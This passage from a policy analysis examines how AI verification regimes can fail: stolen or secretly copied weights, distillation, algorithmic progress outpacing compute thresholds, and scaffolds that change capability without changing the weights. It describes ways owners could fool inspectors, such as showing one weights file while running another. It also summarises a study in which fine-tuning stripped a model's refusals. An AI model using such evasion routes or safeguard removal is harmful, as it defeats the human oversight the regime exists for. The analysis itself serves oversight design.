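Test results hold in all three cases because the copy consists of the same numbers, at least until its new owner modifies it.

After a theft of model weights, the developer's state has still kept its commitments, and the danger comes from whoever has the copy. Rivals that detect the model running at an unknown site must first work out who is running it. The threat of sabotage can even lead to such a theft, since Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights among the covert measures open to a worried state. Theft alone doesn't stop the original project, and it gives a second government the model.

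A secret copy made by the certified state is worse for deterrence, because every statement about the declared site can remain true and still mislead rivals. The state could run the copy on undeclared chips, if it has any. Even without them, a stored copy would keep the state from losing the model if the declared site were sabotaged.

Ordinary security does little here because it protects the owner against outsiders, and in this case the owner holds the keys and keeps the logs. MIRI's design, unusually, treats the site's owner as the adversary. It assumes that the owner has agreed to monitoring, will exploit any gap that carries little risk, and loses everything if caught once. The verifier therefore has an advantage that a company's security team lacks, because it needs to catch only one mistake. People may be a better source of evidence than instruments, because someone had to make the copy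 and would know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims.

Open release differs from both because it is public. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the developer can no longer easily see what users do with the model, whereas the operator of a closed model can ban an account. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee describe an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, using a hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek. No one could have shut that model down centrally.

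Yet open release gives no state a secret lead, because every government learns of it on the same day and can download the same file. Foreign verifiers can also repeat the developer's tests on that file without asking permission, which makes a certificate of test results easier to check. Open release weakens only the certificates based on who possesses the model, and a regime that relied on them would have to control publication as well as theft.

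### What leaks and thefts have happened

RAND's study remains the usual reference for how well a developer protects its weights. It drew on interviews with about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attacker each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
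| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A certificate meant to reassure the United States about a Chinese model, or China about an American one, requires the last of these levels. In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It recommended keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model was serving users, and said that serving users at that level would need further research.

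Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. MIRI's survey refers to an SL5 Standard that requires X-ray examination of components, among other things, so at least part of the specification has been written. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the security levels AI companies have reached are not public. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. In its July 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights, RAND warned that protecting such insights against the most capable states could require years of preparation and restrictions on staff travel and communication.

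RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The cases that became public in 2026 concern accounts, documents and conversations. In January, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Neither case involved weights, but both fit the warning about insights that spread through documents and conversations.

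CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes a more worrying episode for network security. In late July, three researchers from Hacktron, a small company, were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find a weakness in the software behind OpenAI's user forum, but could not exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team had access to the ChatGPT accounts of some forum members, including OpenAI employees whose accounts were linked to internal email. The work took less than three days, and one of the researchers estimated that it would have taken him two or three months without Claude. They did not reach any weights, but a verifier who judged OpenAI's defences sound in early July would have been considering less capable attackers than those possible by the end of the month.

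No theft of weights has been confirmed in these cases, but that is only weak reassurance. RAND noted that advanced, persistent intrusions usually last for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the operations they know of by highly capable states never become public.

### Copying through answers

A rival can reproduce much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a different model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned in September that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations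 found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this.

These are accusations by one side in the rivalry, and the committee's foreword, signed by two Republican chairmen, argues for a particular policy. It is harder to establish how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation than whether distillation happens. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may find direct attacks fairly simple to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model remains hard to catch. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

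Distillation does not make any of the original model's certificates false, because no weights have left the site and the chips there have done what their owner declared. MIRI's bandwidth limits would not prevent it, since the stolen material is the same text that customers pay for. The imitation is a new model with different weights, so the original's test results may not apply to it. It needs its own certificate, but its developer may not want to apply for one.

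### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The best counterargument is that the victim keeps improving its model, while the thief has only the version it stole and needs chips to use it. If the thief cannot run many copies or train successors, the theft may be a serious crime without creating a destabilizing project.

The value of the snapshot depends partly on what the thief could have downloaded for free. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September estimate of just over four months from Mozilla,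 which makes the Firefox browser.

The lag looks longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months according to an October analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a shorter gap. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. One model's performance on one kind of task is narrower evidence than an index, and five months is close to the six to seven months in the October analysis.

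At the pace of 2026, a thief who steals a leading model gets capabilities that will probably be free to download in four to seven months. Once a capability has appeared anywhere, a certificate that a state lacks it stays valid for about as long, unless governments restrict open release. This would change in an intelligence recursion. If the leading project moved at ten times today's pace while open developers stayed at today's, they would need more than three years to match four months of its work. A stolen model would then be worth far more, but it would also fall behind the victim's newest model far sooner.

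### How many chips ten thousand copies would need

How much a shortage of chips limits a thief depends on what the thief wants to do. According to RAND, abusing a stolen model requires only enough compute for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

Suppose the thief wants to run ten thousand copies at once, each producing 50 tokens (about 37 words) a second. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The total is 500,000 tokens a second. MIRI's survey mentions commercial service at "thousands of tokens per second per GPU" (GPUs are the usual kind of AI chip). At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the thief would need 250 chips.

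That figure may be too high, since models that reason over long documents or keep a long working memory run more slowly. The table therefore includes a rate one-twentieth as high. It also includes an extreme case in which every copy has its own set of weights in memory, though an operator would have no reason to do this because one set can serve many conversations at once. According to the survey, a modern rack of 72 chips can hold more than two copies of even the largest models, so each copy would need at most 36 chips. The costs use the survey's figure of $4 million per rack.

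| Assumption | Chips | Racks | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens a second per chip | 250 | 4 | $16 million |
| 100 tokens a second per chip | 5,000 | 70 | $280 million |
| Separate weights for every copy | 360,000 | 5,000 | $20 billion |

An attack that needs only many copies of the existing model, such as a hacking campaign, would probably take between a few hundred and several thousand chips. Any government that can obtain advanced chips could afford that many, and a rich criminal group could afford the lower end of the range. Stolen weights can therefore be useful for such attacks without a huge data centre.

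Training a successor to the stolen model would take far more computation than modifying it, but modifying it would not give the thief a new generation of models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the average rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of that size would occupy 5,000 chips for just over a year or 250 chips for about 21 years. The thief's research workforce would also be much smaller than the victim's, since ten thousand copies are 1 per cent or less of the millions of expert-level researchers that Chan and colleagues expect one leading developer to be able to run.

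There is some evidence that a shortage of chips matters less than this suggests. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The article attributes this partly to American help, and following a leader is also easier than overtaking one. The small gap shows that a state with far fewer chips can stay close behind, but not that it could use a stolen model to pull ahead. The arithmetic above makes that doubtful for anyone with only a few thousand chips.

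A great power already has many more than that. It could load a stolen trillion-parameter model onto one of its own certified sites in about 15 minutes. Counting the machines there would not reveal this, so verifiers would notice only if they were checking which models the chips ran.

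## How better algorithms outdate a compute threshold

A certificate based on training compute can become outdated even if nobody steals model weights, because better algorithms may let a project reach a dangerous capability without exceeding the compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which the parties must declare a project, open it to inspection or abandon it. How soon this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve and where the parties set the threshold.

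Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will, after *t* years, take

**C / g^t**

Suppose verifiers believe that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, and they set the threshold a hundredfold lower, at 10^24. If better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of *g* each year, it will fall to the threshold after log 100 / log *g* years.

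| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Compute for the dangerous model after one year | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |

Widening the margin by another factor of ten makes the threshold last only 2.1 years longer if efficiency triples annually, and less than seven months longer if it grows 60-fold each year. A tenfold error in C changes the threshold's lifetime by the same amounts. With annual tripling, a threshold that should have lasted 4.2 years lasts 2.1 if the dangerous model really takes 10^25 FLOP.

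Existing and proposed compute thresholds vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists treaty proposals with thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and President Biden's executive order on AI required reports above 10^26. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take only 10^21 about ten and a half years later.

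Even the fastest rate in the table is slow compared with the theft of a file. At 60-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 1 per cent a day, so how often the parties revise the threshold matters far more than whether inspectors come daily or monthly. An annual review would be adequate if efficiency tripled each year, but a 60-fold gain would use up nearly all of the hundredfold margin before the first review.

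### Where the rates come from

An early estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and modelled how performance depended on compute and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers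 only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it leaves out gains made after training or by longer reasoning.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each of several scores on a general index of AI capability, MIRI took the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was nearly 60-fold.

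The individual lines range from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. One reason is that the first model to reach a score may have used more compute than it needed. The full post on LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute, but that tenfold saving did not come from progress made within the week. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

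Ho and colleagues had tried much the same calculation in a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and put the result in an appendix because they considered the method quite unreliable. They also warn that a short gap between models can easily mislead, since a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would extrapolate to about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. But their preferred method has weaknesses too. MIRI points out in its post that the method uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, to estimate how much capability rises with compute.

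Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author, who worked on some of them, guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism of one of his own papers, whose statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. That assumption is plainly false, so the true rate could be much slower.

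For a verifier, this uncertainty may be worse than a fast but steady rate. With tenfold annual growth, the hundredfold margin lasts exactly two years. Across the interval from 2 to 50 times a year, it could last from 14 months to more than six and a half years. The verifier would also be estimating a rival laboratory's efficiency from published data, and that laboratory may be keeping better methods secret.

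### Going first and catching up

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of progress that *g* combines. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the best capability anyone has, for a given growth in compute.

Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a follower can distil the leader's model and concentrate on an approach it knows is possible. Distillation can save a lot of compute. In an early case described by Epoch AI, a small model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model.

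The 16- and 60-fold estimates measure catch-up, whereas MAIM is mainly concerned with a state that reaches a dangerous capability first. Nobody can distil a dangerous model until somebody has built it, so a sceptic who applies the 60-fold rate to an unprecedented system is assuming help that its developer would not have. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, but it questions both his figure and Ho's.

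Under a treaty, both rates would apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft of such a treaty, estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have published weights. A developer who had to stay under 10^24 FLOP could learn from those models and would probably approach their level at the catch-up rate. Going beyond the best of them would take new methods, and the slower rate is the better guide for that progress.

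### What DeepSeek-R1 showed about compute

Sceptics often cite DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American policymakers in January 2025. It seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. A certificate based on either threshold would therefore have stayed accurate while a Chinese laboratory nearly matched a leading American one. This is a strong argument against setting thresholds near the compute of the largest current models.

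R1 is weaker evidence about how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. There is no good public estimate of o1's training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less R1 used. R1 also came after o1, so it shows how little compute a capable laboratory needed to follow a demonstrated success, but not that the laboratory could have got there first with the same amount.

The project was also sizeable. At the average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 4 × 10^24 FLOP would keep 2,000 chips busy for 58 days. Estimates of this kind count only the training of the released model, not the experiments that preceded it. A verifier who monitored every cluster of that size could have seen the run if the threshold had been low enough to make it reportable.

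DeepSeek's later work supports the sceptic's point better. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in MIRI's data to score 45 on the capability index. At the end of September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, slightly less than R1 had used. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have allowed both DeepSeek models, even though V3.2-Exp was much more capable than any model in the data when R1 came out. Some of that gain may reflect training aimed at the tests themselves, but probably not most of it.

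### Savings that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that efficiency improves by the same factor every year at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small versions of a modern transformer, the design behind most current language models, and swapped its newer components for older ones. At this scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding generous estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested kept the total below a factor of 100. Ho's trend implies a reduction by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

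Much of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they put the advantage of early transformers at about 350-fold. Combined with the other savings they measured or took from other work, this gives a total saving of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

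If they are right, a compute cap would slow the rate at which better algorithms outdate its threshold. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and as developers scaled up, the methods they already had saved more. A cap would stop that scaling. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale with a hypothetical series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

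This reassurance has limits. The 2023 budgets in the extrapolation were about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a project just under a threshold of 10^24 would already get all the savings that the paper attributes to scale. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better training data, which may be the larger source of gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models and data since 2019 and found that data had contributed more, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept rising in a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

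A cap on compute would also prevent large experiments, which would hide some better algorithms and delay the discovery of others, but it would not stop discovery. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It worked at the scales they had tested but wasted compute at larger ones. A corrected rule followed in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Small experiments would probably not have revealed the mistake. The transformer, however, was already about eight times better than the LSTM in tiny models, so a laboratory limited to such models would have noticed the advantage, even without knowing how much it would grow. A single state outside the cap could also make discoveries that everyone else then copied.

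### How far a threshold can fall

If the dangerous level falls each year, the parties can lower the threshold to match. MIRI's draft treaty allows for this and starts from low thresholds:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, disclose code and data, and need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
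| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

The ban begins at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained below it with current algorithms to be safe, and because it leaves some room for better algorithms.

R1 gives a rough idea of how long a compute threshold would last. If efficiency tripled each year from January 2025, a developer could match R1 with 10^24 FLOP after 15 months and with 10^22 after five and a half years. But R1 already exists, so it is more appropriate to use the rate at which developers catch up with existing models. At MIRI's overall estimate of 20-fold a year, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after less than six months. By January 2027, 10^22 would be enough, and anyone could train a model as good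 as R1 without telling the inspectors. R1 would not provoke sabotage, but the compute needed to match a more capable model would fall below the same thresholds later.

In an emergency, the treaty's technical director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either state could therefore keep a threshold high by refusing to approve a reduction, perhaps because it had just found a better algorithm itself. If the threshold instead fell automatically on a schedule that only both states together could stop, neither could block the scheduled reductions alone.

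A review schedule also has to allow for sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If efficiency also grew threefold in the year between reviews, a threshold would need to be about 22 times lower than the dangerous level to stay valid through one such jump. With 20-fold growth, it would need to be 144 times lower.

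Lowering the threshold can also complicate deterrence. If the limit drops from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a model that a state trained legally last year with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would now exceed it. A rival might treat that model as a breach, even though the state has a valid certificate for it. The parties would have to agree in advance on what happens to such models, or the revision could become a reason for sabotage.

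Eventually the threshold falls so low that it covers hardware too many people own. The draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could break the ban only very slowly.

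Better algorithms would shorten those two years. To keep the delay constant for a given capability, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink as fast as efficiency grew:

| Years after the treaty begins | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 chips | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| 1 | 5 chips | 1.6 chips | 0.8 of a chip |
| 2 | 1.8 chips | 0.16 of a chip | 0.04 of a chip |
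| 3 | 0.6 of a chip | 0.016 of a chip | 0.002 of a chip |

The limit falls below a single H100 after two and a half years in the first case, 14 months in the second and 11 months in the third. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small scales, it may take longer than two and a half years.

Enforcement would become difficult long before that. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, although they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

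A limit on FLOP runs into the same problem. A single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit, in about 12 days. Below that level, inspectors would have to supervise ordinary university research and small companies, and eventually home computers if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. A threshold that starts at 10^24 and falls as algorithms improve would reach 10^21 in a little over six years if efficiency triples annually, or in three years if it grows tenfold annually. That is long enough to be useful, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need some way to slow algorithmic progress.

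### Restricting the research

This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to escape the thresholds, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. A technical body would sort the restricted research into work that governments monitor and work that they forbid. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on that list.

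The approved list would make a certificate much more informative. Inspectors would see the code and training data of every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and test some of the resulting models. They could then measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, instead of relying on published estimates that differ by a factor of 100. But someone who had found a forbidden method would be very unlikely to use it in a monitored run. Inspectors would learn how fast permitted methods were improving, though they might detect a secret improvement only if its owner used it carelessly.

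The draft relies mostly on people to find secret research. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A determined intelligence service could follow a few hundred people, and perhaps a few thousand.

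It would have much more trouble with a handful of people using ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They are particularly concerned about entirely different approaches to AI, which might need far less compute than current ones and could make every threshold irrelevant at once. American law has treated some privately developed nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment of its creation. But an isolated physicist who learned a weapons secret still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who finds a better training method may need only chips already on the market.

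Watching people also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, and interviews and employment records would miss much of that work. To enforce a ban on research, verifiers would have to know what finished models were doing. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than finding out whether somebody is training a new model.

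## How fine-tuning and added software change a certified model

A model can become more dangerous after a verifier has certified it, even if nobody steals it or trains a successor. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but an owner can remove these safeguards with a little more training. Fine-tuning can also teach the model a new skill, such as virology or hacking. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a much bigger job, in which the model attempts a huge number of tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The owner can also improve the model without changing its weights, by giving it a better scaffold (the software built around it) or more time to reason.

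| Change | What an outsider might observe | New fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | A short training job, and answers to requests that the model used to refuse | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for a new skill | A longer job, specialised data and perhaps newly hired experts | Yes |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Heavy use of many chips, perhaps for weeks | Yes |
| New scaffold or longer reasoning | No training at all | No |

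The fingerprint in the last column is a short string that a verifier calculates from the entire weights file. If one weight in a trillion changes, the string is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer can also share the string without revealing the weights.

A new fingerprint proves that something changed, but not what. A developer who corrects a minor fault every week will produce a new fingerprint every week, and the verifier will have to find out each time whether the change matters. The check also works only if it covers the model that the owner runs. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original file intact and store the changes in a small second file, so the fingerprint has to cover everything the chips load. An owner could also show inspectors the certified file and run a different one.

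As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved. The verifier would confirm that the weights and code in use match those it tested. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

### What further training adds

Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained the model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools.

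Safeguards were easy to remove. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its general abilities did not suffer.

In biology, the altered model did much better than the released model on several tests, but much of the gain came from its willingness to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one exceeded the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had added training data to address that weakness. Its average score on four outside tests was about the same as that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level.

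Fine-tuning for hacking did little to improve the model's performance. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level ones. It scored slightly higher than before, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model they tested, including o3, failed completely without hints. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, handled its tools badly or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with knowledge of security. The model had already had extensive training in general skills of this kind.

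These results are moderately reassuring. If a verifier has already tested a version of the model without safeguards, removing them later need not invalidate the certificate. Teaching the model new abilities was much harder than removing safeguards, even with a large budget and some of the best training methods available.

But OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the danger. They used limited training data and simple scaffolds, and the model had already been through so much reinforcement learning that they did not expect more of it to bring dramatic gains. A model without that training might improve far more, as DeepSeek's ordinary language model did when reinforcement learning turned it into R1.

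The study also did not test self-improvement, the ability that matters most to MAIM, although OpenAI's safety framework tracks it alongside biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was not close to a high level of this ability and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to take it there. That may well have been right for gpt-oss-120b, but the judgement covers only that one model from 2025.

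A verifier could use the amount of compute in a model's original training to estimate roughly how capable later training might make it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models built with different amounts of compute. Straight after pre-training, a model built with more compute sometimes scores worse than one built with less, but after further training, the best scores rise much more consistently with compute. The estimate would reflect the best results developers have achieved so far, so a model trained with better methods could exceed it.

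### The same weights with different software

The clearest evidence that scaffolds matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, which are scaffolds used for testing. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories.

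ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the same model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. At low reasoning effort, a verifier using the Standard harness would have recorded 17.5 per cent for weights that could reach 98 per cent with the other harness, and the fingerprint would have been identical.

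The better harness also cost less, using 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was cheaper than the run at low effort. An inspector who expects a more capable system to use more chips or electricity could miss this kind of improvement.

OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize then measured a larger gap itself.

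Part of the gap arose because the Standard harness did not provide a kind of memory that OpenAI's models are trained to use. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work in the real world. Other models gain much less from extra software. When Wallace and colleagues tried additional methods on gpt-oss-120b's hacking tests, including having it choose among several possible next steps, none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. A verifier therefore can't reliably predict whether a new scaffold will greatly improve a model or barely help it until somebody tries it.

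For MAIM, the most worrying scaffold would organise thousands of copies of a model into an automated research laboratory. If the model were already capable enough, its owner could begin an intelligence recursion without changing the weights. The project would then cross the red line that Hendrycks suggests while the model's fingerprint still matched the certificate. Rivals would still have the breakout time in which to respond, but they could not discover the recursion by checking the weights and would have to detect it another way.

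### The exemption problem

Inspectors cannot examine every model, so any regime has to exempt most small, old or civilian models. An exemption is based on the model as it is at the time, but its owner may change it a week later.

Old models are probably the safest to exempt. New scaffolding software could make an old model more useful to criminals, but it would rarely give a state a decisive lead, because rivals could use similar software with newer models. Small models are riskier to exempt, since developers can distil larger models into them and better algorithms keep making them more capable.

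Civilian use is the weakest ground for an exemption because it isn't a property of the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which the personnel department starts using to compare job candidates. European law treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, but nobody has altered the assistant, and it is unclear whether the company has new legal duties. In another example, the provider adds planning and outside tools, and the system begins to contribute to high-risk activities that no operator assigned to it. A coding assistant at an ordinary software company could end up doing AI research just as easily.

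Exemptions can lapse under European law. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and carries systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer who wins this argument must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or turn out to be wrong. This condition is sensible, but it relies on the developer to report the change.

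The guidelines also define "most advanced" relative to other models, so the standard moves as the field progresses. A model could eventually stop counting as "most advanced" without becoming any safer. This would matter little if the danger is that one country gains a decisive lead, because a lead is also relative. It would matter a great deal if the danger is an attack on a power grid, because an older model could still help carry one out.

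### The European one-third rule

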